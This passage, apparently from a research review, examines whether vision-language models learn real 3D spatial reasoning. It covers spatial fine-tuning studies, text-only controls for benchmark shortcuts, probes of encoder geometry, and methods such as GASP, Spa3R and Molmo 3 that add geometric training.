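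In Qwen, the direction may reflect something unrelated to images. The distance between the average text and image states in Qwen3-VL jumps from at most 37 to at least 786 at layer 6, although the model adds image features in its first three layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar jump in text-only Qwen3-4B, where the first token's hidden state becomes hundreds of times larger at layer 7, in nearly the same direction for every input. If Qwen3-VL inherited this feature and its first token counted towards the text average, the calculated direction could mostly reflect that token's state. Removing the direction would then disrupt both the VLM and its backbone. Neither study tests this, but recalculating the direction without the first token would.

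There is little evidence that the structure is three-dimensional. The routes in *navigate* lie on flat ground, and perspective taking can be done on a floor plan. Mental rotation and paper folding come closer to 3D reasoning, and Qwen3-VL-32B lost 55 and 39 points on the easier versions, but it left many answers unfinished. On paper folding, both its accuracy and the share of answers it finished fell from 89% to 50%, so unfinished answers could account for the entire loss.

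## Whether training on spatial questions transfers

General training on images seems to improve spatial reasoning only a little. Many developers therefore fine-tune VLMs on questions about distances, directions and viewpoints, and scores on some spatial benchmarks then rise by 10 to 30 points. The model may have got better at using the images, or it may have learned the form of the questions and their usual answers. Researchers can tell these apart by repeating the training without the images, or by testing the trained model on benchmarks that differ from its training data.

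### SenseNova-SI: eight million questions

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, trained existing VLMs on about 8.5 million question-answer pairs and called the resulting models SenseNova-SI. About 0.6 million pairs are general questions about images, and 3.3 million come from existing spatial datasets. The researchers generated the other 4.5 million from datasets that record where the cameras and objects were.

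The new questions focus on changes of viewpoint, which earlier datasets mostly neglected. Some ask which object in one picture is the same as a marked object in another. Others ask how the camera moved between two pictures, or where something would be relative to an observer elsewhere in the scene.

The table shows scores before and after training for two of the base models, in per cent.

| Benchmark | InternVL3-8B, before | after | Qwen3-VL-8B, before | after |
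|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (indoor videos) | 42.1 | 68.8 | 57.9 | 64.8 |
| MindCube (several photographs of a scene) | 41.5 | 85.7 | 29.4 | 73.8 |
| MMSI-Bench (several images, questions written by experts) | 28.0 | 43.3 | 31.1 | 38.1 |
| ViewSpatial (viewpoints of the camera and of people) | 38.7 | 54.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 |
| SITE (drawn from over thirty datasets) | 41.1 | 47.7 | 45.8 | 49.6 |
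| BLINK (basic visual perception) | 53.5 | 63.9 | 66.7 | 61.9 |
| 3DSR (3D relations in photographs) | 44.3 | 55.5 | 53.9 | 53.2 |
| EmbSpatial (scenes from an agent's viewpoint) | 76.3 | 72.0 | 77.7 | 72.5 |

The gains on MindCube and VSI-Bench mainly show transfer to new scenes. The training data includes MindCube's own training questions and the VSI-590K dataset. Training on VSI-590K alone raised InternVL3-8B to 64.0% on VSI-Bench. On the other six benchmarks, InternVL3-8B gained 9.2 points on average and Qwen3-VL-8B gained 1.5. Qwen3-VL-8B started about six points higher on those six, and its developers had already trained it on some 3D data, so it may have had less to learn from the same questions.

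The gains also shrank as the training data grew. InternVL3-8B gained 15.3 points on MMSI-Bench from the full training set, and 13.9 of those points came from the first 3 million examples. People score 97.2% on that benchmark. Cai and colleagues themselves doubt that more data alone will bring models to a human level.

### The same training without the images

Cai and colleagues trained InternVL3-8B twice on 800,000 of the questions, once with the images and once with only the text, to see how much a model could learn from the wording alone. Scores are percentages.

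| Benchmark | Before | Trained with images | Trained without images | Share of the gain reached without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 42.1 | 60.9 | 50.2 | 43 |
| ViewSpatial | 38.6 | 52.5 | 44.1 | 40 |
| VSI-Bench, debiased | 38.5 | 53.8 | 42.4 | 25 |
| SITE | 41.1 | 47.7 | 42.5 | 21 |
| MindCube | 41.5 | 56.9 | 44.2 | 18 |
| MMSI-Bench | 28.0 | 36.4 | 28.2 | 2 |

The last column divides one gain by the other. For VSI-Bench and MMSI-Bench the calculation is:

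VSI-Bench: (50.2 − 42.1) / (60.9 − 42.1) = 8.1 / 18.8 ≈ 43%

MMSI-Bench: (28.2 − 28.0) / (36.4 − 28.0) = 0.2 / 8.4 ≈ 2%

Without pictures, the model can still learn typical sizes and the expected form of the answers. This knowledge adds 8.1 points on VSI-Bench but almost nothing on MMSI-Bench, where experts wrote each question by hand instead of filling in a template.

The text-only result is better read as a warning about the benchmark, since a developer can gain 8 points on VSI-Bench without teaching a model anything about pictures. It doesn't show that shortcuts produced 43% of the gain in the model trained with images, because that model may have found some of the same answers by looking at the video. The model trained without images may also have become worse at using them, which would lower its score if the tests kept the images. They presumably did, since the "before" scores are the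 model's ordinary ones.

The debiased version of VSI-Bench leaves out questions that are easy to guess. Removing them halved the gain from text-only training, but the benefit of images stayed about the same. Training with images beat training without them by 10.7 points on the original benchmark and by 11.4 on the debiased one. We would expect this if the benefit of images came from better use of the video.

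The ViewSpatial gain is more doubtful. Another table in the same paper gives InternVL3-8B a ViewSpatial score of 52.0% before spatial training, instead of 38.6%, which would shrink the gain from the full training set to under three points. Training only on the true-or-false captions of *Visual Spatial Reasoning* raised the score to 55.9%, slightly higher than training on all 8.5 million pairs did. The improvement may therefore come more from how the model answers the questions than from how it understands viewpoints.

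Cai and colleagues also gave trained models MindCube's questions without the photographs. A model trained only on MindCube's questions scored 51.7% with the photographs and 50.7% without them, so it had learned to answer almost entirely from the wording. SenseNova-SI scored 85.6% with them and 52.5% without. Guessing would be expected to score 33%, so SenseNova-SI had also learned shortcuts based on the wording, but it clearly used the photographs too.

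A stricter test gives credit for a question only if the model answers it correctly with the options in every rotated order. SenseNova-SI fell to 75.6% on this test, and the model trained only on MindCube fell to 23.1%.

The researchers ran the text-only control on about a tenth of the data, so the shares could differ for the full set. Small differences in the table also mean little, because the run on 800,000 questions reached 60.9% on VSI-Bench while a run on a million reached only 56.3%.

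### From artificial scenes to real ones

Training on artificial scenes is a harder test of transfer to new scenes, because the objects, lighting and textures all change when the model is tested on real pictures. In *SIMS-V*, Brown, Ray and colleagues (2025) generated 1,200 indoor scenes in a simulator, recorded walks through them and wrote a program that produced questions with exact answers. They fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 25,000 examples of just three question types and tested it on VSI-Bench's videos of real rooms. Scores are in per cent.

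| VSI-Bench question | In the training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order in which objects appear | yes | 31.9 | 58.3 |
| Distance between objects, in metres | yes | 15.2 | 35.2 |
| Direction of an object | yes | 42.4 | 47.3 |
| Room size | no | 24.1 | 38.1 |
| Which object is nearest | no | 44.1 | 53.8 |
| Route planning | no | 33.5 | 35.1 |
| Number of objects | no | 49.7 | 46.5 |
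| Object size | no | 46.9 | 41.2 |
| Average | | 36.0 | 44.4 |

The average gain was 8.4 points, and 7.7 on the debiased version. The largest gain was on questions about the order in which objects appeared. It is hard to explain by guessing, because these questions have four options and the gain was just as large on the debiased version. But a model can answer these questions by recognising objects and remembering when each came into view, without knowing where anything is.

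Most of the 20-point gain on distances could come from better estimates of the usual scale of a room, since always giving the most frequent answer would score 32.0%. The same applies to room size, where the most frequent answer would score 33.1%. The best evidence of spatial learning is the 9.7-point gain in accuracy on which object is nearest, because the model was not trained on that question and guessing would score 25%.

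Results on other benchmarks depend on the model. LLaVA-Video-7B gained 8.6 points on OpenEQA, a set of questions for agents in real environments, and 4.5 on MME-RealWorld, a set of high-resolution photographs. LLaVA-OneVision-7B has the same vision encoder and language backbone, but gained only 0.1 and 1.1 points from the same training. However, it started at 42.1% on OpenEQA, compared with 34.6% for LLaVA-Video-7B, and the two ended within a point of each other. Training on the simulated rooms may have restored an ability that LLaVA-Video-7B had lost in earlier training, which would explain why it added little to a model that still had that ability.

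Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *3D Primitives are a Spatial Language for VLMs*, used much simpler scenes, made of cubes, spheres, cones and similar shapes. They had noticed that a VLM may miscount the objects in such a picture but place the right number when it writes code to rebuild the scene. They used this to train a model without human labels. The model writes code for each picture, a program extracts the counts, positions and relations from the code, and the same model then trains on tasks and questions made from this information.

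The table shows scores on photographs, in per cent, after training on pictures of shapes alone.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-8B, before | after | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench, 2D questions | 70.3 | 80.0 | 75.2 | 76.6 |
| CV-Bench, 3D questions | 76.8 | 80.1 | 71.8 | 66.6 |
| BLINK | 57.1 | 59.2 | 54.4 | 53.7 |
| MMSI-Bench | 30.7 | 29.2 | 27.5 | 26.6 |

Training on coloured shapes improved Qwen3-VL-8B's answers about photographs. The gain was largest on the 2D questions, about counts and positions in the flat picture, and smaller on the 3D questions, about depth and distance. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 5.2 points on the 3D questions. When Liu, Qian and colleagues added other viewpoints of the same scenes to the training, Qwen3-VL-8B ended 3.6 points below its starting score on the 3D questions.

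Some of Qwen3-VL-8B's gain may not be spatial. Before training, it scored below the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 4.9 points on the 2D questions and by 9.4 points on HallusionBench, which tests whether models describe things that aren't there. Training on shapes then raised its HallusionBench score by 17.1 points. It may mainly have learned to give its answers in a form that the scoring program accepts, which would explain why a newer model started behind its predecessor and then jumped ahead.

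### New kinds of question

If training gives a model a better grasp of space, it should also help with questions unlike those in the training data. Yeh and colleagues compared specialised models with the general models they were built from. SpaceR-7B and ViLaSR-7B gained 14.2% and 12.7% on VSI-Bench but lost up to 7.7% on other spatial benchmarks, including MMSI-Bench. Yeh and colleagues conclude that the models memorised the patterns of particular datasets.

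Cai and colleagues retested several specialised models on the eight benchmarks they used to test their own. The next table shows how many points each specialised model's score differs from that of the general model named in the second column.

| Specialised model | Compared with | VSI-Bench | Average of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceR-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +9.3 | −2.8 |
| ViLaSR-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +12.3 | −1.1 |
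| SpatialLadder-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +17.9 | −0.4 |
| VST-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +23.2 | +5.5 |

The first three rows broadly support Yeh and colleagues, although the details differ. Here SpaceR-7B and ViLaSR-7B scored 0.6 and 3.4 points higher than their base model on MMSI-Bench. All of these scores are within about five points of the 25% expected from guessing, so the small rises and falls don't mean much. VST-7B, which was trained on about 4 million examples, is a clear exception and did better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on all eight benchmarks.

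Fine-tuning can damage skills that the new data doesn't exercise, so losses on other benchmarks don't prove that a model learned nothing real about rooms. SpaceR-7B, for example, lost 6.3 points on BLINK's tests of basic perception, which could have happened whether its gain on VSI-Bench came from shortcuts or from the videos. The text-only control is a better test of where a gain comes from, and comparing a model with its base better shows whether the gain extends to other tasks.

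SpatialLadder shows how much the answer depends on the choice of benchmarks. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, built the model by training Qwen2.5-VL-3B on only 26,610 examples. They trained it first to mark where objects are in a picture, then to answer spatial questions about single images, sets of views and videos, and finally used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning.

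On three benchmarks outside its training data, SpatialLadder averaged 50.8%, compared with 43.6% for its base model. On ViewSpatial, its score rose from 32.0% to 48.5% on questions asked from a person's viewpoint but barely changed on those asked from the camera's viewpoint (39.5% to 39.6%). A general improvement in answering multiple-choice questions should have raised both scores. Cai and colleagues also measured a gain of about eight points on ViewSpatial, so the improvement is repeatable. But in their retest, SpatialLadder scored lower than its base model on five of the eight benchmarks, including drops of 5.7 points on BLINK and 5.1 on SITE. The three benchmarks that Li and colleagues had tested happened to be ones on which the model improved.

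In *Spatial-DISE*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) generated more than 12,000 puzzles about rotating, folding and combining 3D shapes, matching them to flat projections, and working out the hidden face of a cube. Training on these puzzles raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on a separate set of 559 puzzles from 26.1% to 47.0%, compared with 76.8% for people.

Huang and colleagues then trained the model on one family of puzzles at a time, and most of the benefit stayed within that family. Training on combining 3D parts added 3.9 points on static 3D puzzles, which are about the fixed structure of an object, but training on static 3D puzzles made the model clearly worse at combining parts. Training on combining 3D parts also helped with a range of flat puzzles, while training on static 3D puzzles helped with few of them or did harm. The results suggest several separate skills, some of which share useful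 steps, more than a single improved sense of space, which should have helped more evenly.

The puzzles also helped on five outside benchmarks, shown here in per cent. SpaceOm is a model already specialised in spatial questions.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before | after | SpaceOm, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 75.9 | 77.4 | 68.8 | 70.3 |
| SAT | 65.3 | 69.3 | 46.7 | 49.3 |
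| SPACE | 28.7 | 32.2 | 27.2 | 32.6 |
| OmniSpatial | 21.8 | 34.0 | 27.9 | 34.3 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 19.3 | 22.6 | 31.1 | 33.7 |

All ten scores rose, though most by only a few points. SPACE and OmniSpatial include tasks that require imagining how an object changes, as many of the training puzzles do, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the training helps mainly on tests with a similar structure. Some starting scores are also suspiciously low. Guessing gives about 29% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, so Qwen2.5-VL-7B was below chance both before and after training. Li and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 34.6% on those questions, which suggests that its starting score of 19.3% here reflects a problem with the form of its answers. The 12-point gain on OmniSpatial may have a similar cause, since the two models started six points apart and ended almost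 level.

Most of these benchmarks let the model choose from a list of options, and a score on such questions may overstate what it could say unaided. Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *SPATIALAB*, wrote 1,400 questions about cluttered real scenes and asked each one both with four options and without any. GPT-5-mini scored 54.29% with options and 40.93% without. Guessing can account for that drop. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, then:

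k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.543, so k ≈ 0.39

That is close to the score without options. People's scores fell further, from 87.57% to 64.93%, and guessing explains only about four points of that drop, so the open questions must also be harder to answer or mark. Given Wasi and colleagues' comparison, a trained model that improves on multiple-choice questions may not improve as much when it has to produce the answer itself, because it could have become better at ruling out unlikely options.

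### Text and action

None of the gains above comes from a text-only test, so they can't show whether the language backbone itself learned about space. The nearest case is a test in which Cai and colleagues had SenseNova-SI control a simulated robot arm on EmbodiedBench's spatial tasks, without further training. The model sees the scene and follows instructions that include words like "left" and "on top of". The prompt also gives the position of every object as three coordinates, so much of the perception is already done. The model has to match the objects to the instruction and plan the movements.

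InternVL3-8B completed 10.4% of the tasks before the spatial training and 16.6% after it. When the prompt also identified the objects by name, its success rate rose from 20.8% to 33.3%. GPT-4o completed 37.5% with the first prompt and 45.8% with the second. These percentages are consistent with a set of 48 tasks, which would mean the trained InternVL3-8B completed three more tasks than before with the first prompt and six more with the second. Differences of that size could be due to chance. Training on spatial questions may help a robot, but this test is too small to show that it does.

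### What seems to help

Variety in the training data has the strongest support. Cai and colleagues trained InternVL3-8B on ten datasets separately. None of the ten models scored above 29.0% on MMSI-Bench, where the untrained model scored 28.0%, and all ten did worse than the untrained model on MindCube and SITE. VSI-590K shows the pattern most clearly: it raised VSI-Bench by 21.9 points and lowered MindCube by 14.8. The mixture of 800,000 questions isn't much larger, judging by that dataset's name, and it improved every benchmark in the control experiment. (Its gain on MindCube owes something to MindCube's own training questions.)

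Leaving questions about single images and sets of views out of SpatialLadder's training lowered its average accuracy by 16.4 points and also hurt its performance on videos.

*SIMS-V* seems to show the opposite, because its three question types worked better than a mixture that copied all but one of VSI-Bench's types. A model trained on 25,000 examples of the three types scored 44.4%, close to Gemini 1.5 Pro's 45.4%. Brown, Ray and colleagues found that simulated counting questions could even make a model worse at counting in real videos. Adding question types is evidently not enough if some of them teach the model the wrong thing. SenseNova-SI's variety is also different, since its data covers many kinds of scene and camera as well as many kinds of question.

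Questions about changing viewpoints may be especially useful. When Cai and colleagues trained a model on more than a million of them, its performance on working out the 3D structure of objects rose by 46.1% from its starting level. Training on simple relations like "left of" and "behind" lowered performance on 3D structure by 61.5% and on viewpoint questions by 19.2%. But viewpoint questions don't always help. Yeh and colleagues turned measured matches between points in different views of a scene into questions, such as which labelled point in the second image matches a marked one in the first. Training two models on these questions changed none of their twenty spatial scores by more than 3.5 points, and 11 fell. The same matches were more useful as a direct training signal inside the network.

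The case for mixing in general data is plausible but less well tested. Although its training data included 0.6 million general questions, the SenseNova-SI version of InternVL3-8B fell from 92.1% to 84.9% on reading documents and from 55.6% to 49.4% on MMMU's college-level questions, while it improved by 3.2 points on MMBench, a broad test of image understanding. *SIMS-V* used no general data, and LLaVA-Video-7B's score on general video questions fell by only 0.2 points. But that model trained on 25,000 examples instead of millions, so training had far less opportunity to degrade its general abilities. A fair test would compare models trained on the same spatial questions with and without the general ones.

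Reinforcement learning has added little so far. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce given answers, while in reinforcement learning it tries its own answers and a program rewards the good ones. Removing reinforcement learning from SpatialLadder lowered its accuracy by 2.1 points, while removing supervised fine-tuning on spatial questions lowered it by 9.4. Having the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy by 0.8 points.

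Training a model to reason in writing before answering lowered its score in Cai and colleagues' experiments. A model trained to answer questions about direction immediately scored 40.6% on VSI-Bench, while versions trained to reason first scored between 17.0% and 31.8%. With a larger training set, written reasoning reached 49.2%, but reinforcement learning then lowered this to 43.1%. The researchers found that long chains of spatial reasoning tended to contradict themselves. They tried only a few forms of reasoning and one reinforcement-learning method, so a better design might still help. SpaceR-7B also relied on reinforcement learning and gained little outside VSI-Bench, but its training data was narrower than VST-7B's or SenseNova-SI's, so either the method or the data could explain the result.

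## Whether 3D geometry is present inside the model and used

When a VLM gets a question about depth or viewpoint wrong, its vision encoder may not have captured the scene's 3D structure, or its language backbone may not be using what the encoder captured. Researchers can't distinguish these faults by accuracy on spatial questions alone, so they also examine the vectors inside the model.

### Reading geometry from the vectors

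A probe is a small network trained to read one property from another network's vectors. To test for depth, researchers keep the encoder E frozen and train only the probe g, so that g(E(image)) comes as close as possible to the measured distance at each patch. If the probe works on new pictures, the vectors contain depth in a form that a simple network can read. This doesn't show that the VLM uses the depth information, and *Amnesic Probing* gave the same warning about information in hidden states generally. If the probe fails, the vectors may still contain depth in a form too complicated for the probe to read.

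Knowing a scene also means recognising the same place from another viewpoint, which cross-view correspondence tests. Researchers mark a point in one picture, then find the patch in a second picture whose vector is most similar to that of the patch containing the point. The match is correct if both patches show the same physical point.

Suppose a room has two identical chairs, one two metres from the camera and the other five metres away. The photographer takes a step to the left and takes a second picture, in which the distances are about the same. The marked point is on the seat of the near chair, and its vector has these similarities with patches in the second picture (1 means the same direction):

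- near chair's seat: 0.80
- far chair's seat: 0.84
- tabletop: 0.35

The best match is the far chair, which is wrong, even though the vectors clearly distinguish chairs from tables. The vectors would also have to reflect where each chair is to match the correct one.

### What encoders contain and VLMs overlook

Mohamed El Banani and colleagues ran both kinds of test in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024). Probes could read depth and surface orientation well from the best image models, such as DINOv2, which learns from images alone. They did much worse with CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions. The models could match points across views when the camera had moved only a little, but their accuracy fell sharply as the viewpoint changed more. They had learned a lot about visible surfaces but did not represent them consistently from different sides.

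*Hidden in Plain Sight*, by Stephanie Fu, Tyler Bonnen and colleagues (2025), compared VLMs with their own vision encoders on tasks such as judging depth and matching points. Reading the answer from the encoder's vectors worked much better than asking the VLM, which often did little better than chance. The information was still accessible in later parts of the VLM, so the projector hadn't destroyed it. The researchers conclude that the language model limits performance because it uses the visual information poorly and relies on patterns learned from text.

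A direct readout has an advantage because researchers design it for one task, while a VLM also has to interpret the question. Still, the study is good evidence that a wrong answer about depth doesn't prove that depth is missing from the model. But El Banani and colleagues' results suggest that the encoders themselves are weak when the viewpoint changes a lot. Later work trains the backbone to use geometry and measures whether its answers improve.

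### GASP: geometric training inside the backbone

Yeh and colleagues designed a training method called GASP (Geometric-Aware Spatial Priors) and applied it to LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. During training, a small extra network at every layer of the backbone learns to match points between video frames. This training also updates the backbone's attention weights, which control how image patches exchange information. The researchers then discard the extra networks, and the VLM answers questions from ordinary images without 3D input.

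The videos come from DL3DV, a large collection of 3D scenes. Software uses depth maps and camera positions to calculate where a point in one frame should appear in another. It rejects the match if the calculated depth differs from the depth map by 5% or more. This produced about 1.75 million sequences of 8 to 24 frames. The models also trained on general video questions to preserve their other abilities.

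GASP uses two geometric training signals. The model's similarity scores give each candidate patch j a probability pⱼ of being the match. If the true match is patch m, and dⱼ is the depth at patch j, the signals are, slightly simplified:

correspondence loss = −ln pₘ

expected depth = Σ pⱼdⱼ

depth loss = |dₘ − expected depth| / (dₘ + expected depth)

Suppose the model gives a probability of 40% to the near chair and 60% to the far one. The correspondence loss is −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92. The expected depth is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.8 metres, so the depth loss is 1.8/5.8 ≈ 0.31. If training changes the probabilities to 90% and 10%, the losses fall to 0.11 and 0.07. The depth loss also trains the model to separate things that look alike but are at different distances, though it can't help with identical chairs at the same distance.

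### How well the trained models match points

Yeh and colleagues tested the models on 200 videos left out of training and counted a match as correct if it was within two patches of the true position. Accuracy was below 5% without GASP and above 70% at the best layer with it. Average accuracy, apparently across layers, was about 26% for both GASP models in their final settings.

They also measured how well matching survives a longer gap between frames:

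robustness = accuracy at a given gap / accuracy at a gap of one frame

At a gap of 24 frames, the GASP models kept more than 85% of their one-frame accuracy. The baselines kept less than 5% of theirs beyond a gap of eight frames. These are ratios, so a model that matched 70% of points correctly at a gap of one frame would score 85% by matching about 60% correctly at a gap of 24.

The baseline figures are weak evidence that the original models contained no geometry. Yeh and colleagues compared the vectors that determine which patches attention draws on, without training a probe. *Hidden in Plain Sight* tested whether the information was accessible anywhere in the VLM. Both results can be right, because the backbone could hold enough information to match points without using it to direct attention.

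The comparison may also favour GASP. The paper's appendix describes this procedure for models that have no matching network, which suggests that Yeh and colleagues scored the GASP models with their trained matching networks. If so, the 70% partly measures those networks, which the finished VLM no longer has. Training similar networks on the frozen baselines would give a fairer comparison.

### From matching points to answering questions

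The more important test is whether GASP improves answers. The control models in the table were trained on the same general video questions but without the geometric signals. Scores are percentages.

| Question | LLaVA, control | LLaVA, GASP | Qwen, control | Qwen, GASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position (All-Angles Bench) | 22.7 | 40.9 | 34.1 | 52.8 |
| Number of objects (VSI-Bench) | 23.5 | 52.5 | 33.8 | 41.6 |
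| Direction of an object (VSI-Bench) | 32.4 | 41.2 | 34.3 | 40.6 |
| Route planning (VSI-Bench) | 24.7 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 30.4 |
| Order of appearance (VSI-Bench) | 11.5 | 22.0 | 26.5 | 35.0 |
| Combining views (BLINK) | 42.1 | 57.1 | 41.5 | 53.4 |
| Relative depth (BLINK) | 44.4 | 48.4 | 78.9 | 80.7 |
| Spatial relations (BLINK) | 53.1 | 47.6 | 80.2 | 88.8 |

The 29.0% gain on VSI-Bench in the paper's abstract is LLaVA's gain on counting alone. Averaged over the four VSI-Bench question types in the table, LLaVA gained 14 points and Qwen about 6.5. The paper doesn't report GASP's results on the other four types, which ask about sizes and distances.

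These gains are evidence of transfer because the geometric training contained no spatial questions, so the models couldn't have learned from it how VSI-Bench questions are worded or which answers are common. The matching task doesn't involve the names of objects. To improve on camera position, a model had to use what it learned from matching points to answer correctly in words. Both models gained about 18 points on that question, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual model. Training on written questions made from the same point matches had barely helped, so extra exposure to the videos is a poor explanation for the gains.

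The counting results are less convincing, because always answering "2" would score 62% on VSI-Bench's counting questions, more than either GASP model. LLaVA began so far below this that it could have gained many points just by giving more plausible numbers. Its score for order of appearance was below the 25% expected from guessing, both before and after GASP. Its 57.1% on BLINK's task of combining views could still be luck, because guessing would score about 50% and the published percentages are consistent with a set of only 133 questions.

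Better matching didn't always lead to better answers either. Yeh and colleagues varied how much training could change the models' weights. For Qwen, going from the smallest setting to the largest raised average matching accuracy from 18.2% to 32.5% but lowered its VSI-Bench average from 37.3% to 33.2%. For LLaVA, both rose at first, then the VSI-Bench score fell while matching kept improving. Yeh and colleagues suggest that large changes to the weights may damage the language ability needed to answer.

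### Geometry that the model receives but underuses

If a VLM's image encoder lacks 3D geometry, one remedy is to add a second encoder that has it. VGGT, a network trained to reconstruct 3D scenes from ordinary images, estimates depth and camera positions, and researchers can feed its internal vectors into a VLM alongside those from the usual encoder. In *Render to Reason*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding VGGT's vectors helps once a VLM has been trained on spatial questions.

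They found that it helped very little on questions that take several steps. They attribute this to the training questions, which a model can largely answer from ordinary visual features and general expectations, so training does little to teach it to use the new vectors.

Their remedy is to train the model to predict a view it hasn't seen. The model receives five video frames and the camera position of a sixth. It then divides the sixth view into a 16-by-16 grid and labels each patch with a broad class such as floor, wall, table or seating. Geometry determines which surfaces are visible from the new position, and the ordinary visual features identify them. On held-out examples, the model labelled 67.0% of the patches correctly. Copying the labels from whichever input frame matched best scored 57.6%, so the model had learned to adjust for the new viewpoint.

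The table shows results for InternVL3.5-4B, in per cent. *ReVSI* is the corrected version of VSI-Bench. In 3D-Point-QA, the researchers' own test, arrows mark points in the image and the questions are about their distances or positions, so the model doesn't have to find objects by name.

| Training | VSI-Bench | ReVSI | 3D-Point-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial questions only | 62.9 | 44.9 | 55.3 |
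| With VGGT's vectors | 63.0 | 45.8 | 57.0 |
| With unseen-view prediction | 61.6 | 45.9 | 60.6 |
| With both | 64.6 | 48.0 | 59.9 |

VGGT's vectors alone added 0.1 points on VSI-Bench and 0.9 on ReVSI, and unseen-view prediction added another 1.6 and 2.2. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the vectors added 1.0 and 0.8 points, and the prediction task added another 1.2 and 1.0. The improvements are consistent but small, and each appears to come from a single training run.

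The third row of the table gives the most direct evidence on whether ordinary VLMs contain geometry. Without VGGT's vectors, unseen-view prediction raised the 3D-Point-QA score by 5.3 points, more than VGGT's vectors did alone. The frozen vision encoder must therefore already have contained some geometric information that training only on questions had left unused. The drop on VSI-Bench suggests that this information wasn't enough to improve answers to more complex questions.

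Wu and colleagues also switched off VGGT's vectors after training. On *ReVSI*, InternVL's score fell by 5.5 points if it had trained without the prediction task and by 7.3 if it had trained with it. The larger loss suggests that the task made the model rely more on geometry. But switching off a component after training can exaggerate how useful it is, since the 5.5-point loss is much larger than the 0.9 points the model had gained from adding the same vectors.

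The benefit carried over modestly to MindCube, which the models hadn't trained on. InternVL scored 37.6% before any spatial training, 39.8% after training on questions, 37.1% when VGGT's vectors were added, and 41.9% when unseen-view prediction was added too. But on scenes where the camera turns on the spot, the final model scored 32.0%, below the original model's 37.5%. Such views were rare in its training data.

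### How geometry reaches the backbone

How the added vectors enter the VLM can matter as much as what they contain. In *Spa3R*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) first trained a separate encoder without any language. It compresses VGGT's vectors for several views into 256 vectors, from which a decoder must predict the features of views the encoder hasn't seen. They then froze this encoder, attached it to Qwen2.5-VL-3B and trained the VLM on spatial questions.

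| Added geometry | Numerical questions | Multiple choice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4 | 43.5 | 50.9 |
| VGGT's vectors | 60.5 | 49.5 | 55.1 |
| Spa3R, appended to the input | 58.5 | 43.7 | 51.1 |
| Spa3R, through cross-attention | 60.4 | 56.8 | 58.6 |

Jiang and colleagues raised the average by only 0.2 points when they appended Spa3R's vectors to the input sequence, but by 7.7 points when they used cross-attention, which lets each image patch draw information from those vectors before the patches enter the backbone. The Spa3R encoder was the same in both cases, so the VLM that gained 0.2 points had the geometry available but didn't use it. The researchers suggest that it relied on familiar visual tokens instead, though they didn't test this explanation.

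A probe gave a rough measure of the depth information in the Spa3R encoder. Spa3R predicted the features of unseen views from eight given views, and a small network estimated depth from those predictions. After one scale correction per scene, 64% of the estimates were within about 25% of the measured depth, and the typical error was 0.57 metres. The estimates are accurate enough for a rough layout but not for fine detail. Using Spa3R instead of VGGT's vectors raised multiple-choice scores by 7.3 points and left numerical scores unchanged.

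VGGT's vectors added 4.2 points here, much more than in *Render to Reason*. The Qwen2.5-VL-3B baseline was weaker, at 50.9% against 62.9% and 66.0%, so it had more room to improve. The two studies also combined the vectors with the VLM in different ways and used different numbers of frames. Underuse therefore depends on the model and the training. Both studies trained on indoor scans from the same collections as VSI-Bench's videos, so their results on it are weaker evidence of transfer than GASP's.

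In *HiSpatial*, Liang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of PaliGemma 2, a 3-billion-parameter VLM, on spatial questions generated from about 5 million images. One version received only the image, while the other also received 3D coordinates for every pixel, which a separate network had estimated from the same image.

On a benchmark of sizes and distances, the original model scored 21.2%, the trained version with pictures 72.4%, and the version with coordinates 79.3%. The coordinates raised accuracy on horizontal distances between objects from 71.3% to 86.9% but made almost no difference to widths and heights. Since the coordinates came from the same picture, the picture must have held information about distance that the trained version without them hadn't extracted. But most of the improvement over the original model came from training on the questions, not from adding coordinates.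 Some of that improvement could be from practice at giving measurements in the expected form.

Liang and colleagues also report that adding basic tasks, such as giving the 3D position of a point, consistently improved more complex spatial reasoning. This fits GASP's result that learning geometry can help with questions that never appeared in training.

### What this implies about ordinary image-text training

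Training a model to predict captions and answers doesn't reliably teach it to use geometry, at least in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The clearest evidence is GASP, which improved answers about camera position by changing the training signal, without giving the finished model any extra input.

Ordinary training may still teach models something about 3D space. *Hidden in Plain Sight* found usable information about depth and correspondence in VLMs that answered badly, and training InternVL to predict unseen views helped even when its vision encoder was frozen. These experiments also don't show that larger models need special geometric training. On *ReVSI*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 60.9%, ahead of the best *Render to Reason* model at 54.5% and GPT-5.2 at 50.9%. The training data for Gemini 3 Pro isn't public, so its lead could come from scale, 3D supervision or both.

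The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has since trained a general-purpose VLM with large-scale 3D supervision. *Molmo 3*, from December 2026, has versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Its training covers the distance to a point, the orientation of a surface, the location of the same point across views, even where it is hidden, and 3D boxes around objects. Ai2 built 11 new datasets for the model. The second of its two training stages uses 22.32 million examples, some of which are for general image and video tasks.

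Molmo 3 was better than Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra at estimating the depth and surface orientation of marked points, so much larger general models still fall short on some basic geometric measurements. But Molmo 3 had trained directly on both measurements, so its lead doesn't show that it reasons better about scenes in general.

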